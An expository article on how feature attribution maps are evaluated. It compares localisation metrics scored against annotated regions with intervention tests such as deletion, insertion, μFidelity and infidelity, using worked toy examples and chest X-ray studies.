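# Evaluating feature attribution methods: acting on what they highlight versus checking it against annotated regions

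## What an attribution map claims and how the claim can be scored

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by scoring each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, for how much it contributed to that output. The scores for one input form an attribution map, which for images people usually draw as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and scientists use them to look for patterns that a model has learned from data.

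A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about the model, so researchers need a way to score it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics. Two of the approaches conflict. A localisation metric measures how well the highlighted area matches an annotated region, which is a box or mask marking where the relevant object lies. An intervention-based metric, which needs no annotation, alters the highlighted parts of the input and checks whether the model's output changes as the map implies.

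### From a model and an input to a map

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and assigns a real number to each input variable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives this definition formally and adds that the central question is what "importance" means. Many methods return signed attributions, which are positive for variables that raised the output and negative for variables that lowered it. Many are also designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x is the input and x′ is a reference input that represents the absence of content, such as a black image or an average of the training data.

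Five kinds of method come up again and again:

- Gradient methods score each variable by how fast the output changes when that variable changes slightly.
- Integrated Gradients averages those gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the real one, and multiplies each average by how far its variable moved.
- Grad-CAM, built for convolutional image networks, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, sums them into a coarse heatmap and keeps only the positive part.
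- Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and takes the resulting drop in the output as the patch's score.
- Shapley-value methods, which come from game theory, average the change a part makes when it joins each possible set of the other parts.

Most of this work was developed for classification, where a model assigns an input to one of several categories. A regression model instead predicts a quantity, such as a river's discharge or a person's age from a photo of their face. Engineers also train regression models as fast stand-ins for slow physical simulations, a use that Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) survey in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) warn against applying classification methods to regression unchanged. A regression output usually has a unit,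 such as dollars or degrees, and a suitable attribution method gives scores in that unit. A regression model also lacks the natural zero that a classifier has at the decision boundary between classes, so the user must choose the value against which to explain the prediction.

Take an invented model that prices a house from a photo. It starts at 10, adds 4 if a pool is visible and subtracts 3 if a road is visible, in tens of thousands of dollars. A photo with both gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. The house itself plays no part in the calculation. (Real models do estimate prices from pictures, and *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (2020) applies Grad-CAM to that task.)

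The pool gets +4 and the road −3 when the reference is a photo with neither, for which the model predicts a price of 10. The two scores sum to 1, the difference between the original photo's predicted price of 11 and the reference's 10. If the reference is instead the same photo without its road, the model predicts 14, the pool gets 0 because both photos contain it, and the road still gets −3. Both sets of scores are correct because the first explains the difference between 11 and 10 and the second the difference between 11 and 14. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so when it is used for regression it cannot show the road's −3.

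### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

In the house model, the pool adds 4 whether or not there is a road, so occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all return the same scores once the reference is fixed. When features interact, correct calculations can give different scores depending on the method and the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁ · x₂, at the point (1, 1). From the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values each give both features ½. Occlusion gives both features 1, since removing either one takes the output to 0, and its scores sum to 2 although the output rose by only 1. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second.

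A plain gradient can differ from other attribution methods even when a function has only one feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then flattens. At x = 1 the gradient is about 0.034, which makes the feature look nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients from a reference of 0 gives about 0.993, the full increase in the output between x = 0 and x = 1.

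*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) showed the same thing on a regression task whose outcome was generated as X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. Koenen and Wright trained a network on 2,000 cases and compared the attributions on 1,000 more. Gradient methods scored X₂ at close to 1 in every case, because the output rises by one unit for each unit of X₂, whatever its value. Methods with a reference of zero gave X₂ an attribution of about 2 on average, because 2 is its average value. When the reference is the average instead, the attribution is the difference between 2 and the value of X₂ in each case. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and less of it because some methods are worse than others. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly defines two explanations of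 the same kind as disagreeing when they differ in how they mask features or handle interactions.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. On an image classifier, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of just 0.001. But agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a simple linear model to the outputs for masked copies of the image, scored whole segments rather than pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses on how to settle a disagreement described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no rule at all.

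There is some evidence that regression is the easier case. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of scoring the columns of relational databases. Most of the methods ranked the columns similarly when the model predicted a number, but agreed much less when it predicted a category. The result is only a hint about maps of single inputs, because each score was for a column across a whole dataset. Agreement also doesn't show that a ranking is right, since three of the four methods remove columns and measure the effect, and would share any fault that the removal introduces.

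### Why nobody can look up the right answer

We cannot settle such disputes by comparing each map with the true attributions, because no list of those attributions exists for an ordinary trained model. The training data pair each photo with a price, but they cannot record which pixels the network relied on, because that depends on what the network later learns. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth for real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason. An outline of the bird in a bird photo is not a substitute, since the model may also rely on the background.

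Two models can even make the same predictions in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that agree in their predictions and reports that the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. The share was above 60% on a text dataset with 856 features and below 20% on a banknote dataset with four. These figures are based on attribution scores, so any faults in the scoring affect them too. Still, they fit the point about the bird, that knowing every feature that predicts the label doesn't tell us which of them a given model uses.

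Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". The first is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, including any the model should not be using. They adopt the second meaning and define a part's true contribution as the model's output on the full input minus its output with that part removed.

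Removing parts of an input and measuring the effect could produce the missing list, but on natural data something has to replace whatever is removed. The replacement may add artefacts of its own or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore work with synthetic data, where they can remove a part cleanly. The multiplication example shows a second difficulty, because removal there assigns more credit in total than there is to share. The house model avoids both problems only because it is invented and anyone can read its formula.

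### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without a list of true attributions, an evaluator has to decide what a map should agree with. Faithfulness is a map's agreement with what the model uses, and plausibility is its agreement with what people expect to matter. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two, and thought this dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

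They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because odd-looking highlights would alert them to wrong answers. But the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer, so a map can be useful to people without being faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels. Evaluators need to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and labels bias the test towards what the model should have done. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter more to the model, which can be tested by erasing the supposedly important parts and seeing whether the decision changes. Deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore parts in order of their scores, grew out of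 the same idea.

Comparison with human highlights measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes it as a common way to do so. Sarpong and Commey say that localisation metrics conflate the two, and that a map can match the annotated region perfectly while misrepresenting the model.

Intervention-based metrics measure faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can lead to different verdicts.

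### Two maps of one photo

In the photo that the model prices at 11, annotators have drawn a box around the house, which is reasonable because the house is for sale. Two attribution methods each produce a map.

Map A highlights the house and fills the box exactly, so it gets the maximum score on a localisation metric. But the predicted price stays at 11 when the house is painted out of the photo.

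Map B gives the pool +4 and the road −3. Both lie outside the box, so the map fails the same metric. If its scores are correct, the price should fall to 7 without the pool and rise to 14 without the road, and the model does return those prices.

The example favors Map B because features can be removed cleanly, they do not interact, and the annotators happened to box something the model ignores. If they had boxed the pool and the road, a map that highlighted those two would have passed both tests. The annotators' choice is also reasonable, because a pricing model that ignores the house is a poor one, and their box records what a better model would use.

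A version of this dispute had already come up within Shapley-value methods. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of handling absent features. The interventional way breaks the statistical link between the absent features and the rest, while the observational way keeps it. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features that did not include body mass index. Interventional scores gave body mass index no credit, while observational scores gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

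Interventional and observational attributions each did better in one of the practical tests by Chen and colleagues. On a model of loan defaults, they moved applicants' features to the average in order of attribution score, and the interventional order lowered the predicted risk much faster. In a search for 40 causal genes among 1,000 in partly simulated data, the observational ranking found more of them. They concluded that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the world.

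Map B is faithful to the model, and Map A to the annotators' view of what a house price should depend on. The two approaches to evaluation differ in whether they judge a map against the object in the photo or against the model that set the price.

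## The case for checking maps against annotated regions

A radiologist can see whether the bright patch in a heatmap over a chest X-ray covers the diseased area. A localisation metric measures that overlap as a number. People who use these metrics want a model to base its answers on evidence an expert would accept. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, argue that accuracy is not enough in medicine, and that a model's explanations must match clinical reasoning before doctors can trust it.

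Some researchers treat the annotated region as the standard of accuracy. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, introduced a variant of Integrated Gradients whose reference input is a nearby image that the classifier labels differently. They judged its maps against boxes around the objects and called the maps "more accurate" than earlier ones.

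The check also takes little computation. It needs a map and an annotated region but no altered inputs, so nobody has to decide what should replace a removed patch. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, obtained Grad-CAM maps for all 14 diseases from a single run of their convolutional network. By contrast, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, needed 256 altered copies of each X-ray to test maps by covering one cell of a 16 × 16 grid at a time.

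A low score can be a useful warning about the model, as Map B's was in the house example. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) provides some evidence of this from medicine. It examines vision-language models, which answer in text when given an image, on X-rays where radiologists had outlined the disease. No attribution method put more than 22% of a map's total attribution inside the outline. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays scored clearly above a shuffled baseline on every metric, so the task was possible. The low scores don't show whether the vision-language models ignored the disease or the maps failed to show what the models used.

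### Four ways to compute the score

A(p) is the map's score at pixel p, R is the annotated region, and S is the set of pixels that score at least some threshold τ.

- The pointing game takes the pixel with the highest score and counts a hit if it lies in R. The result for a dataset is hits / (hits + misses).
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the highlighted area and the region by the area they cover together: |S ∩ R| / |S ∪ R|.
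- The energy-based pointing game, or relevance mass, is the share of positive attribution that falls in the region: Σ A⁺(p) over pixels in R, divided by Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels. A⁺ is the map with its negative scores set to zero.
- Pixel average precision (PxAP) combines all thresholds. At each one, precision is |S ∩ R| / |S| and recall is |S ∩ R| / |R|. Going from the highest threshold to the lowest, PxAP adds up precision × (the increase in recall since the previous threshold).

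Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the annotated box covers 20 of them. A map gives 20 pixels a score of 4 and the other 80 a score of 1, and 15 of the 20 high-scoring pixels lie in the box. The high-scoring pixels and the box together cover 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 pixels, so the IoU is 15/25 = 0.6. The box holds 15 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 65 of the map's total score of 160, or 41%. At a threshold of 4, precision and recall are both 0.75. At a threshold of 1, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. PxAP is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.61.

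A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same score, is a useful comparison because it puts 20% of its mass in the box without highlighting anything.

| Metric | Map with 15 of its top 20 pixels in the box | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Pixel average precision | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Pointing game, ties broken at random | 75% chance of a hit | 20% chance of a hit |

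The pointing game has no definite result here because 20 pixels tie for the highest score. Some software picks the first tied pixel, counting from the top left, so the result depends on where the five stray pixels are. Ties are common with methods such as LIME, which give every pixel in a segment the same score.

The metrics can also give different results on real maps. In *Attention Without Grounding*, the method with the best pointing game score hit the radiologists' outline in 44–51% of cases but put no more than 20% of its attribution mass inside it.

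### Choices that move the score

The score a map can get by chance depends on the size of the annotated region. In the pointing game, a randomly chosen pixel scores a hit with probability equal to the region's share of the image. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* puts that share at 0.09% for microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the eye's blood vessels, and at 1.62% for all lesion types combined. It also reports a lenient version that accepts any peak within 15 pixels of a lesion. A disc of that radius is 30 pixels wide and covers about 700 pixels, while the median microaneurysm box is only 2.5 pixels wide.

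Chapagai and colleagues correct for the region's size by dividing the share of attribution inside the region by the region's share of the image. They call the result enrichment. A uniform map always gets 1, and the map in the example gets 0.41/0.20, or about 2. The correction is incomplete, because the highest possible enrichment still depends on the region's size. The maximum is 5 for a region that covers a fifth of the image and 2 for one that covers half.

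IoU also depends on the threshold, which sets the size of the highlighted area. If that area is ρ times as large as the annotated region, the IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ, however well the two line up. Researchers set the threshold in different ways. *TALON*, a study of breast scans, keeps roughly the top 20% of pixels. *RadPRISM* (2026) tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on one set of X-rays, then applies the best one to another set.

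Qiu shows how much the choice of threshold matters for class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. At the usual threshold, half of the map's range, the predicted boxes had a median area 5.9 times that of the radiologists' boxes, and a box of that relative size cannot have an IoU above 0.17. Raising the threshold to 0.7 on the same maps cut the ratio to 2.1. The share of predictions with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%.

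When the annotation is a box, the evaluator also needs a rule for drawing a box around the highlighted pixels, which may form several separate areas. Qiu compared three rules on Grad-CAM and on a new method, PACE, which multiplies a class activation map by a map of how unusual each patch of the X-ray looks compared with other patients' X-rays. With a box around the largest highlighted area, PACE beat Grad-CAM by 64% to 57% at an IoU threshold of 0.1. PACE lost by 42% to 56% when the box surrounded the area containing the peak, and by 44% to 56% when it surrounded all the areas. An IoU result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the box rule.

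### From finding objects to judging explanations

Localisation metrics come from weakly supervised object localisation, in which a model trained only on image labels such as "dog" must show where the dog is in a photo. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, used the pointing game to test how well maps distinguish the objects in a scene. They wrote that they ultimately wanted maps to locate things as well as explain a classifier's decision.

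One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples shows how the two goals can conflict. Their map for the tag "father" fell mostly on the child in a family photo. They took this as a sign that the classifier relied heavily on a child being present when it applied the tag, which is useful to know about a model. But the same map would count as a miss if it were scored against a box around the father.

Published localisation scores on a standard set of bird photos had risen from 49.4% for class activation mapping to 62.3% for later methods. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) called such improvements illusory in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Some researchers had chosen their settings by checking results on the test images, and one group had picked its threshold after looking at a few examples. Both practices relied on location labels that the task was supposed to do without.

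Choe and colleagues gave six methods the same small set of labelled images for tuning and scored each at its best threshold. Under those conditions, the five newer methods made no major improvement on class activation mapping. A model trained directly on the labelled images did better than any of the six. They also proposed PxAP so that results would no longer depend on one choice of threshold.

These repairs make the comparison between localisation methods fair, but the score still does not measure how well a map explains the model, because the box around the dog is by definition the right answer only when the task is to find the dog.

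### A test on chest X-rays from three sites

In a recent large-scale medical example, Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks, a convolutional DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

Localisation metrics can be used to score people as well as models, so doctors can easily interpret the results. For 520 findings at Stanford, a separate group of radiologists marked the most representative point, and 88.8% of their points fell inside the reference outline. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer.

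Results varied widely by disease. On the NIH images, the DenseNet-121 peak fell in the right box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, a target so large and predictable that Qiu could match it with a box in a fixed position. On the Hanoi images, the peak fell in the right box for 5.3% of cases of thickening of the lung's lining.

DenseNet-121's maps matched the annotations more often when the model had detected the disease. At Stanford, the map's peak fell inside the outline for 68.7% of the findings the model detected, against 54.1% of all annotated findings, as one would expect if correct detections are based on the diseased area. The transformer showed the opposite pattern, with 15.1% for detected findings and 36.8% for all annotated findings. However, Grad-CAM agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP on the transformer and may have explained it badly.

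Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether an implausible map could warn doctors of a wrong prediction. About half to two-thirds of the diseases the models reported were false alarms. Since new patients arrive without annotations, they measured enrichment over the whole chest, which software can outline automatically. For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both true findings and false alarms. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence never raised the error-detection score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

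This is probably because a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its map highlights the chest too. The chest is a coarse target, and checking maps against the lesion itself might work better, but someone would need to have found the lesion already.

### What the scores presuppose

Every localisation metric needs an annotated region, and annotated regions are scarce even in medicine. The NIH collection contains 112,120 X-rays, but Qiu counts only 880 with boxes, and these cover 8 of the collection's 14 diseases. A single radiologist drew each box after seeing the disease name that software had extracted from the patient's report. Experts also differ on how far a region extends. When two groups of radiologists outlined the same 1,294 findings under the same instructions, the median area of one group's outlines was 68% of the other's.

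Regression datasets usually have no annotated regions. Nobody can outline the part of a face that shows a person is 43, or mark the days in a rainfall record that account for a river's discharge, the way a radiologist can outline a tumour. To check maps against regions in regression tasks, researchers have to construct data in which they know the relevant region in advance.

The evidence must also be compact. The pointing game uses a single pixel, and IoU is perfect only when the map covers exactly the annotated region. If a model predicts age from skin texture all over the face, a correct map will be spread out and will score low against a small box around the eyes.

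Localisation metrics also don't check whether an attribution has the right sign. Suppose the annotators in the house example had boxed the pool and the road. Map B would get a perfect score of 1 on the energy-based pointing game, because its only positive attribution, the pool's +4, lies in a box. A map that wrongly gave the road +3 would also get a perfect score, even though that error is serious for a model that predicts prices.

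Finally, the model has to rely on what people annotated. Choe and colleagues use photos of ducks as an example. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head makes "duck" 90% likely, a patch of water makes it 60% likely, and a patch showing a duck's feet makes it 30% likely (the numbers are invented). Any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. Choe and colleagues prove that thresholding these probabilities can recover the object only if every part of the object is at least as good evidence for the label as every part of the background.

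The proposed remedy is to add photos of water without ducks and of ducks with their feet showing. This would help a localisation method, but it changes the model's training data. A map of the existing model should show that the model relies more on the water than on the feet, but a map that shows this scores lower against the annotated regions.

Qiu found that PACE located disease best at loose overlap thresholds under the usual box rule, but its maps agreed least with how covering patches of the X-ray changed the prediction. On DenseNet-121, its rank correlation with that change was 0.15, compared with 0.22 for class activation mapping. Half of PACE comes from a second network that the classifier does not use, so PACE can highlight disease that did not affect the prediction. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for locating a finding and class activation mapping for explaining the model.

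### Training a model to keep its attributions inside boxes

If a model ignores the annotated object, developers can train it to pay more attention. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, minimise

total loss = classification loss + λ × localisation loss,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. One of their localisation losses is the energy-based pointing game score with a minus sign. At each training step they compute a map for one object in the photo and adjust the network so that more of the positive attribution falls inside that object's boxes.

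Training a model so that its maps match annotated boxes works with very few annotations. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photos, boxes on 25 training images raised the energy-based score by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a standard measure of classification quality, fell by 0.3 points. The loss built from the energy-based score produced the best energy-based scores, and another loss, which pushes the map to fill the box evenly, produced the best IoU. By choosing the loss, developers can decide in advance which metric their model will do well on.

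A higher score after training with a localisation loss is weak evidence about what the model uses. The loss acts only on the map, so the score can rise either because the network stops relying on the background or because it changes so that the attribution method no longer registers the background.

Accuracy on unusual photos is better evidence. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, then tested it on mixed backgrounds. Using boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%. That accuracy would not have improved if the maps had changed but the network still relied on the background as much as before. On ordinary photos, tighter localisation usually reduced accuracy somewhat, because an object's surroundings help to identify it.

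Faruqui and Dubey ran a similar experiment on chest X-rays with 224 models, covering seven diseases, eight training losses and four weights. They penalised attribution outside radiologists' boxes, which lowered peak accuracy by about 1% in the comparison they plot. Heavier penalties raised the share of total attribution inside the boxes but lowered the share of the most salient pixels that fell inside, even though the penalty was meant to increase that second share. A third measure counts a box as covered if just 1% of its pixels are salient. Ordinary training did well on it because its maps were so diffuse that they touched most boxes.

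One way to check whether a change is merely cosmetic is to score the trained model with attribution methods not used in training. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for three image classifiers, using two such methods for each. Pointing-game scores rose in five of the six cases, including from 37.9% to 48.9% for ResNet-101 with Grad-CAM. The training had therefore not just suited the maps to one method, although Chen and colleagues caution that overlap with an annotated region does not prove that a model relies on it.

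They also trained models without the attribution penalty, using the same object outlines only to blank out photo backgrounds at random. Averaged over three networks and two datasets, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary training, 67.6% with blanked backgrounds and 68.6% with the attribution penalty. Blanking backgrounds produced roughly three-quarters of the gain without using any attribution maps, so most of the gain cannot count as evidence that correcting the maps improved the models.

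## The case for changing what a map highlights and watching the output

Supporters of intervention-based metrics treat an attribution map as a claim about causes, so they expect it to survive an experiment on the model.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argued for changing what a map highlights and watching the output, using the example of a photo of a car on a road. A classifier may label the photo "car" partly because of the road, but a map that correctly highlights the road scores worse when compared with a box drawn around the car. They therefore wanted to keep people out of the evaluation. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had made a similar point, writing that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask." In their example, the missing strokes on the left of a handwritten 3 are part of the evidence that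 it is not an 8, but an outline of the digit leaves out that empty area.

Annotated regions are also little help when the model is wrong, a limitation that *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) raises against the pointing game. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a network detected a cow in a photo of several sheep. The photo has no cow to annotate, so there is no region to compare the map with. Their map highlighted a black sheep, and an evaluator can check that by covering that sheep and seeing whether the probability of "cow" falls.

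The law sometimes requires the model's actual reasons. A US lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to describe factors the lender really scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender could otherwise give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

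### Removing and restoring parts in order

Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Turn the highest-scoring pixels black and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

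A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Samek and colleagues had earlier proposed the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They removed patches in order of attribution and averaged the drop in the output f:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k from 0 to L,

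where x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. The result for a dataset is the average over its images. They replaced each 9 × 9 patch with random pixel values and stopped after 100 patches, about 16% of the image, because they cared mainly about the top of the ranking.

Suppose a photo has four equal patches, showing a road, a car, trees and sky, and a classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.1, plus 0.5 if the road is visible and 0.3 if the car is visible. One map ranks the patches road, car, trees, sky, and another ranks them car, trees, sky, road.

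| Patches removed | Probability, road-first map | Probability, car-first map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Area under the deletion curve** | 0.275 | 0.575 |
| **Area under the insertion curve** | 0.725 | 0.425 |
| **AOPC** | 0.58 | 0.34 |

The road-first map does better on all three measures. With a box around the car, however, it would lose the pointing game.

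Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values in the two tests for practical reasons. An oval patch restored to a plain background can look like a balloon to a classifier, and a blurred background makes such accidents less likely. But blur works poorly for deletion, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. (Either replacement can also make the image unnatural.)

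RISE, which was introduced in the same paper as the deletion and insertion tests, did best on both. It runs the model on thousands of copies of an image with random parts blacked out, and gives a pixel a high score if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. On a standard image classifier, its deletion area was 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and its insertion area was 0.727, against 0.677. Some of its lead on deletion may be because RISE and the deletion test both black out pixels.

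A deletion score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Samek and colleagues used the removal of patches in random order, and on one set of scene photos the gradient maps did worse than this baseline. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports a similar failure in current vision-language models. It greys out the top-scoring eighth of an image and repeats a question that the model had answered correctly. On questions about text in photos, this changed 53% of answers with AnswerMap's own maps, 19% with the model's attention maps and 8% with random regions. On more general questions, the figures were 22%, 3% and 4.5%, so the attention maps were no better than random regions.

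Deletion and insertion can rank methods differently, because deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If a photo shows two dogs, either one may be enough for the answer "dog", in which case removing one changes little. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on a vision-language model with seven attribution methods. It scored the model's log-likelihood for its own response from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the original. Restoring the top 15% of pixels raised the score to 23.5 for a method called TAM, the best of the seven. But removing the top 15% lowered TAM's score to 79.3, and only two methods lowered it less.

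Gong and colleagues first checked their maps with these tests, then trained the model with a reward for attribution inside annotated boxes. Researchers can therefore use the two approaches to evaluation in sequence, first intervening to establish that the maps describe the model and then using boxes to change it.

### Whether a part pushed the output up or down

Deletion and insertion curves test only the order of the scores. A user may also want to know from a map whether each part of the input raised or lowered the output, by how much, and what would happen after a particular edit. Each of these needs a separate test.

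An evaluator tests direction by changing one part and checking whether the output moves the way the sign implies. In the house photo, a map that gives the pool +4 and the road +3 ranks the two correctly by strength. But the price rises when the road is removed, so the road's sign is wrong. Two of the eight intervention-based metrics that Shanklin and colleagues compare cannot detect this error because they record only the absolute change in the output.

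In classification, the correct sign for a feature's attribution score can depend on whether the evaluator records the class's raw score or its probability. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower its probability. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" both have a raw score of 2, and a feature raises them to 3 and 5. The probability of "dog" falls from 50% to 12% because "wolf" gained more. A regression model with a single output has no other classes to consider, but the evaluator still has to compare a fall in its output with the sign of the attribution score to judge the map.

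In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested strength and direction separately inside GPT-2, a small language model. They split the activity of one layer into features, trained a linear classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from them, and scored the features with SHAP, a Shapley-value method. Then they strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

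SHAP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects when signs were ignored and −0.05 when they were included. The classifier's raw weights had a correlation of 0.10 without signs and 0.41 with them. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used a small neural network as the classifier, three attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none reached 0.3 with the measured effects.

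Part of the failure on direction comes from averaging scores over many reviews, since scores for individual reviews did better. The experiment also used SHAP to explain the classifier but intervened on GPT-2. The two may use the same feature differently, so a low correlation doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong about the classifier.

### How large the effect is

Adding 10 to every score in a map doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the deletion or insertion results either. Evaluators can test the size of the scores by treating them as predictions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does this for language models, using the summed scores of any set of sources to predict the effect of removing that set. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes tests that require only a proportional response from tests that require an exact match. Requiring an exact match also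 checks the low scores, because changing a part with a small score should then have a small effect.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a proportional test, now often called μFidelity. It draws random sets S of input features, all of the same size, and sets them to their values in a reference input. The score is

μ = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced) ),

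where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. A perfect score is 1.

The exact version is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. For a change I to the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses, it is the average squared gap between forecast and result:

infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Zero is perfect. When a change simply removes parts, the forecast Iᵀφ is the sum of their scores.

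The table shows these tests applied to four maps of the house photo. Removing only the pool lowers the price by 4, removing only the road raises it by 3, and removing only the house leaves it unchanged.

| Scores for pool, road and house | Order of strength | Signs | μFidelity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −3, 0 | right | right | 1.00 | 0 |
| +4, +3, 0 | right | road wrong | 0.32 | 12.0 |
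| +8, −6, 0 | right | right | 1.00 | 8.3 |
| +3, −4, 0 | wrong | right | 0.99 | 0.7 |

The map with doubled scores fails only the infidelity test. That failure is serious for a model that predicts prices, because the map's score for the pool is $80,000 instead of $40,000. The last map ranks the features in the wrong order, but its infidelity is much lower than the doubled map's because each of its errors is only $10,000.

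Checking only that the scores add up to the right total is a much weaker test. Scores of −3 for the pool and +4 for the road correctly sum to 1, but both signs are wrong. Sarpong and Commey also note that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this check trivially.

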